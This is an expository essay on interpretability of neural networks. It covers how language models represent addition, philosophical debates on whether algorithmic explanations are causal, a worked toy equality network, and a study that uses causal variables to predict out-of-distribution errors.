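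The heuristics are less useful for predicting errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more heuristics matched the prompts the model got wrong than those it got right, although they had expected the opposite. On the prompts it got wrong, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support. To predict a particular mistake, someone would have to add up the contributions of thousands of neurons, which is close to running the model. The heuristics are better for predicting which problems the model will do worse on when someone switches off a given group of neurons.

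Errors look different when a model writes a long sum one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. It writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

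where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. For 36 + 63 it is 0.9, and a small error in the estimate could produce a carry where there should be none.

This predicts off-by-one errors in digits, mostly where Φ is close to a whole number, and the model's errors followed that pattern. The activations also changed smoothly with Φ. The evidence comes mainly from reading activations and from the distribution of errors, so it does not show that the model uses Φ as proposed. But a rough estimate of size would do much the same job as the size path in Claude, without computing an exact carry as the schoolbook method does.

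### Numbers outside the tested range

The helix formula assigns a position to any number, including numbers left out of the fit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the circle for 100 without any number ending in 3, those numbers still fell roughly where they should. But GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, so the same fit does not directly extend to them. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so the lookup features cover them all, but the size path has to work for numbers of the right magnitude. The bag of heuristics gives no general rule for numbers outside the catalogued patterns.

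Long numbers take up several tokens, and none of the three explanations describes how a model combines them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training improved a model's internal representation of remainders, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. Finding a helix within the tested range is therefore not evidence of a rule that works beyond that range.

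Researchers could look more closely at how existing models combine the two helices. In small networks, Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock procedure from the pizza procedure by checking whether the right answer's logit depended on the difference between the two numbers. The same check would help show whether a large model rotates one number by the other.

To test whether a model adds by rotation or by looking up stored digit pairs, researchers would need to control its training data. Suppose a model learned to add from examples that never combined a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. A table of digit pairs would have no entry for 36 + 59, but a rotation learned from other pairs would still give a last digit of 5. The result might depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. When Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, the models developed circular representations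 if numbers were split into several tokens, but if each number was a single token, the representation varied with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

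## How causal and algorithmic accounts relate

For addition, the clock procedure and many of the heuristics seem to describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. Perhaps an algorithmic account is always a causal account with coarser variables, as some philosophers think. Others hold that explaining what a system computes is a different kind of explanation, which does not cite causes.

### An algorithm as a coarse causal model

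Geiger and colleagues, whose paper introduced the equality network, defend the causal view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an output is to identify what made a difference to it, and so to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This is the interventionist account of explanation, which James Woodward developed.
2. Any algorithm can be treated as a causal model. In a Turing machine, for example, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, the variables are the cells of the tape. An intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol and blocks any attempt to overwrite it.
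3. A network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching results. This is the condition of causal abstraction.
4. Running the algorithm therefore answers what-if questions about the network. By the first premise, it explains the network's output causally.

They take the first premise from Woodward without arguing for it. The second rules out a definition that only specifies which outputs go with which inputs, because it has no intermediate steps to intervene on. The third is the most disputed, because the triviality results show that a network can easily meet the condition if the alignment map is unrestricted.

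On this view, whether something is a cause depends on the choice of variables. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call X a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. In the circuit of three comparisons, B₂ ("the second pair matches") is a direct cause of the answer. This is consistent with h₃ and h₄ not being direct causes of y in the network, where they affect y only through the second hidden layer.

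### Views on which the explanation is not causal

The philosophers Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi argued in 2016 that computational explanations track formal dependencies, not causal ones. The equality network outputs "different" when one pair matches and the other does not, and part of the explanation is that an XNOR gate gives 0 for the inputs 1 and 0. This is a fact of logic, which nothing caused and no intervention could change.

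But explaining the output requires both the fact of logic and the fact that the network's units carry out these comparisons. The second fact could have been otherwise, since the units would not carry out the comparisons if the −0.99 in the output weights were +0.99. An algorithmic account therefore has a logical part and a part that interventions can test.

Geiger and colleagues also name Gualtiero Piccinini as a dissenter. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini argues that a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process inputs according to a rule. A rock with the right causal structure would not qualify, because it has no such function. Piccinini adds this requirement to the causal one without denying that a computer's parts affect one another.

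Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, makes the more radical claim that the explanations people usually want of a neural network's output are, strictly speaking, not causal. A trained network is a mathematical function, and mathematical objects do not cause anything. The chip that runs the network has causes and effects, but people who ask why a network gave an output usually want to understand the function, which is the same on every chip.

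Buijsman keeps almost everything else in Woodward's account. For Woodward, an intervention on a variable must cut that variable off from its usual influences, affect the output only through it, and be unrelated to anything else that affects the output. Overwriting h₄ meets all these conditions if we replace "affects" with "determines mathematically".

The main difficulty is justifying why we explain outputs by inputs and not the reverse, since an equation can be read both ways. Software can even find the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output, so "if the answer had been 'same', the input would have been this one" can also be true. Buijsman answers that every run of the network computes the input's effects in a fixed order. Overwriting y doesn't change h₄, because the computer has already calculated h₄. Buijsman accepts that this direction may depend on causation in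 the machines that run the network.

The causal and mathematical views therefore give the same answer to every what-if question about a network, provided the hardware works. They differ if, for example, a memory fault sets h₄ to 0 during a run. The fault causes the wrong output on that machine but does not change the mathematical function.

The mathematical view is better suited to explanations that hold for every network of a certain kind. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. If a disease is more common among women than men, then, except in special cases, no test that estimates a person's risk can meet three common standards of fairness at once. In a smaller example, the equality network needs both h₃ and h₄ because no single unit that reads x₃ and x₄ directly can detect an unequal pair. The proof in the section on attribution graphs establishes this for all possible weights,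 which patching could not do.

### Marr's levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. The table applies them to the equality network.

| Level | What it describes | In the equality network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | what the system computes, and why | whether two pairs show the same relation |
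| Algorithmic | the steps and representations it uses | compare each pair, then compare the results |
| Implementation | how its parts carry out the steps | the weights and ReLUs, and the chips that run them |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level but lack an account of it at the other two levels.

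Causal statements can be made at more than one of these levels, so the levels don't separate causal accounts from algorithmic ones. "h₄ fired" is a causal statement at the implementation level, and "B₂ was 0" can be one at the algorithmic level. The levels do help distinguish between rival rules. The rule that counts the 1s is right about the equality network at the computational level, because it gives the right answer for all sixteen inputs, but it is wrong at the algorithmic level.

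Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations at each layer. The rule with three comparisons would need a separate step for the second hidden layer to fully meet the second standard.

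Different people also need different levels of explanation. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) turns Marr's levels into questions about what a system does, why, how and where, and matches these questions to the people who deal with the system. If a bank uses a network to assess loans, a teller needs to know what the inputs and the output stand for, while an engineer who maintains the network has to find and change the variables between them.

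### Why a complete trace explains little

The most detailed explanation of an output is a list of every activation in the run that produced it, like the one in the first section for the equality network on (1, 1, 0, 1). Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. A trace exists for every network and every input, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

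Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that such derivations are genuine explanations. They use the philosopher Carl Hempel's classic account, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Their example is a network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. The weights serve as the laws and the pixel values as the facts, and together they entail the classification. Adding layers makes the deduction longer but no less valid. They conclude that complexity makes an output harder to understand but not harder to explain.

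Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that a list of weights is not a law, because Hempel required laws to be general and a description of a trained network is a long conjunction of particular facts about its weights. This objection loses some force because the function that the weights define applies to any input, and Páez says earlier in the same chapter that models resemble laws for that reason. Páez also objects that nobody can check which weights a network is using, since many settings would fit the training data equally well. But anyone with the network's files can read the weights directly.

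A more basic weakness of the trace is that it does not show which of its numbers affect the answer. On (1, 1, 0, 1), h₁ and h₃ are both 0, but setting h₁ to 1 changes the answer and setting h₃ to 1 does not. Someone who also has the weights can work out this difference, but only by calculating what would happen under each intervention.

Traces are also long, with 144 calculated values across all sixteen inputs, whereas three comparisons cover the same cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to this kind of compression, but say a short description must also make sense to people. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

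### Choosing how coarse a cause should be

If both "h₄ fired" and "only one pair matches" can be causes of the answer, we need a reason to prefer one of them. In a 1992 paper on how mental states can have effects, Stephen Yablo suggested preferring the proportional cause, the one that includes everything the effect required and nothing more. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "it was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would not have pecked at blue.

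The equality network answers "different" on eight of its sixteen inputs, so a proportional cause of that answer should hold on exactly those eight.

| Possible cause on (1, 1, 0, 1) | Inputs where it holds | Of these, answered "different" |
|---|---|---|
| The input is (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| h₄ fires | 4 | 2 |
| h₄ fires, and h₁ and h₂ do not | 2 | 2 |
| The second pair does not match | 8 | 4 |
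| Only one pair matches | 8 | 8 |

"h₄ fired" is not proportional, because the answer can be "different" when h₄ does not fire, and h₄ can fire without making the answer "different". "Only one pair matches" is proportional. If we hold fixed that the first pair matches, "the second pair does not match" is also proportional, because it separates the four "different" answers from the four "same" ones. As with activation patching, the best explanation depends on what we hold fixed.

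Proportionality doesn't identify the algorithm, because "the number of 1s is odd" also holds on exactly the right eight inputs. An intervention distinguishes the two candidates. If we set h₁ to 1 on (1, 1, 0, 1), the hidden units are as they would be if neither pair matched, and the answer changes to "same", but the input still contains three 1s. Proportionality also allows empty explanations. For example, "y is above 0" is perfectly proportional to the answer but only restates it.

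In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a different account, in which a coarse property can explain an effect without producing it. A common illustration is a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecules would. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that certain things happen while the hardware produces them.

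In the equality network, if the second pair does not match, either h₃ or h₄ fires, and whichever one fires causes the output. The program explanation doesn't specify which unit fired, but it shows that the other would have produced the same output. It also makes sense of the finding that many circuits can carry out the same computation, because a rule can describe the computation without specifying which circuit carries it out.

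Yablo would call the mismatch the cause, while Jackson and Pettit would reserve the word for the unit that fired. For Woodward, both make a difference to the answer. These views differ on what counts as a cause, but not on what the network would do under any intervention, so someone who wants to predict or repair the network has little need to choose between them.

### When the network is wrong

Errors are harder for an algorithmic account to explain. As described in the first section, the equality network wrongly answers "different" for the input (1000, 0, 1, 0), where neither pair matches. The rule with three comparisons classifies this output as an error but doesn't explain why the network produces it.

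A causal account does better. Lowering x₁ from 1000 to 199 changes the answer to "same", so the answer was wrong because the first difference was so large. We can also find a rule that covers this case. Let D be the larger of the two differences and d the smaller. The network answers "different" when

D − d > 0.99(D + d)

which simplifies to D > 199d. The network's exact rule is therefore "answer 'different' if one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's". On 0s and 1s it agrees with the simple rule in every case, and on other numbers it predicts every error.

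Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would have to be the model itself. The rule with 199 is a small counterexample, since its one line gives the network's answer for any four numbers. A large language model may have no exact rule nearly as short.

The choice between the two rules for the equality network resembles a puzzle in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke defines "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all of their past answers fit both operations. When they say that 68 + 57 is 125, a sceptic can ask what about their past meaning of "plus" makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

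The equality network's weights show that it follows the rule with 199 and not the simple one. One might conclude that the weights settle which rule a network follows, but Kripke raised two problems for a similar argument about calculating machines. An actual machine is finite, so many programs fit everything it will ever do. It can also break down, and whether a given output is a breakdown depends on which program its designer intended.

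The second problem applies to the equality network if a fault holds h₄ at 0. A second pair of (0, 1) then counts as a match, and the network gives the wrong answer on all four inputs with that pair. We can describe the network as comparing both pairs but failing at one step, or as correctly following another rule, on which the second pair counts as unequal only if x₃ is greater than x₄. Both descriptions predict all sixteen answers.

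The simple rule is more useful here than it was with (1000, 0, 1, 0) because it helps locate the error. On (1, 1, 0, 1), the final comparison works correctly, but the hidden units are in the state that stands for B₂ = 1 when B₂ should be 0. Geiger and colleagues would say that these units misrepresent the second pair. Under the more exact rule, they misrepresent nothing, because the network does what that rule requires.

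They therefore see reasons to keep a simple rule even when a more exact one is available. The simple rule may predict better overall. It may also describe what the network is being pushed towards, if a larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and corrects them. Such correction could replace the designer's intention as the standard in Kripke's account, since nobody chooses the program of a trained network. But a network that isn't being corrected would need some other standard.

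### A right answer by an unusual route

A network can also produce the expected answer in an unexpected way. Millière and Buckner suggest treating memorisation as the default explanation to rule out when a language model does well on a test, because its training data may have contained the questions.

We can build such a case by adding one unit to the faulty equality network:

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₄ − x₃ − 2)

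For inputs of 0s and 1s, s is 1 on (1, 1, 0, 1) and 0 on all others. If we add 0.01 × s to the sum before the last ReLU, the network again correctly outputs "different" on (1, 1, 0, 1). It has memorised this one answer, since h₄ is still stuck at 0.

Neither the output nor the rule reveals this, since both give "different". Intervening on the network does, because setting s to 0 changes the answer to "same". But to see that the route is unusual, we need a comparison, which the rule provides. Under the rule, the answer should depend on the units for the second pair, so replacing their values with the ones from (1, 1, 0, 0) should change it to "same", but the network still answers "different".

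The unusual route can produce a wrong output when the inputs change. On (2, 2, 0, 0), both pairs match, and the original network correctly outputs "same". In the altered network, s is 2, y is 0.02, and the output is "different".

### The argument from generalisation

Geiger and colleagues use a similar concern to argue that not every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A contrived alignment map may be enough for a fixed list of inputs (see the section on triviality), but researchers usually want to know how the network behaves on new inputs too. They may also want to predict what it will do after further training, and the tasks they care about often have no precise definition.

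Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the rule with three comparisons, we would expect it to work for arrows that point up or down too, since the child only has to recognise whether two arrows point the same way and treat the result like any other match. If the child fails, we should conclude that the mental state we took to stand for "same" stood at most for "same shape" or "same expression".

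A network must likewise apply the old rule to new inputs. According to Geiger and colleagues, we can expect this only if the rule's variables correspond to representations the network itself uses. This is also part of the reason to prefer linear maps, since later layers can easily use what these maps extract. Decompilation provides some related evidence, because in the main tests it worked only for models that could handle inputs longer than those in training.

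The argument doesn't show that a network's own representations are enough. The equality network compares the pairs with its own units and still fails on (1000, 0, 1, 0). Someone who knows the rule also needs to know the range of inputs for which the network's parts follow it.

### Predicting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's causal variables helps predict how well it will do on unfamiliar prompts. They mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, on five tasks: indirect object identification, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, following an instruction, and judging whether an item's price lies between two bounds. An algorithm for the price task checks each bound separately and answers "yes" if the price passes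 both checks.

For each task, the researchers took an algorithm from earlier work and used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the algorithm's variables. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. The model made more mistakes on the new prompts, and the researchers aimed to predict which answers would be wrong.

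Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's value from the run on a new prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers know what answer each run should then give if the value plays its role in the algorithm. The more often the model gives the expected answer, the more likely they judge its answer to the new prompt to be right.

They compared this with two common methods. One uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe on activations chosen without regard to their causal role to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows some of the results. Each score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

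| Task and change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Answer's probability | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
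| Following an instruction, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The probability and probe columns show the best score among the versions tested. Counterfactual simulation scored best in eight of ten such comparisons, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

On familiar prompts, it had no such consistent advantage. An ordinary probe did better on the price task, scoring 0.96 against 0.91, and the answer's probability did slightly better on multiple choice. Many activations were correlated with right answers on familiar prompts, but few of these correlations held when the prompts changed. Most of those that held were in places where interventions also changed the model's answers. This directly supports the argument from generalisation, since the variables that helped with new inputs were ones the model used.

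Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which requires less computation. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value and treats low confidence as a sign of a wrong answer. It was less reliable, scoring only 0.61 on indirect objects in another language.

Counterfactual simulation needs both a causal and an algorithmic account. Researchers use the algorithm to work out what answer each altered run should give, then intervene on the model to check whether it gives that answer. The method therefore works best when they already know the algorithm. On multiple-choice questions about subjects from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only the format the questions shared, and the method's advantage was small. The method also does not predict which wrong answer the model will give, only whether its answer will be right.

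Among the variables and locations tested, those with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions on familiar prompts. But some representations in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted poorly on unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model correctly computes the values in these representations whether or not its final answer is right.

The method also assumes that right answers come from the usual procedure, which isn't always true of the equality network with the fault and the memorised answer. That network answers thirteen of the sixteen inputs correctly, including (1, 1, 0, 1). If we copy h₁ to h₄ from the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) into the runs on those thirteen inputs, only one of them gives "different", because the copied values are all 0. Counterfactual simulation would therefore classify the network's correct answer to (1, 1, 0, 1) as wrong.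 For the same reason, it would classify the answer to (2, 2, 0, 0) as wrong, which it is.
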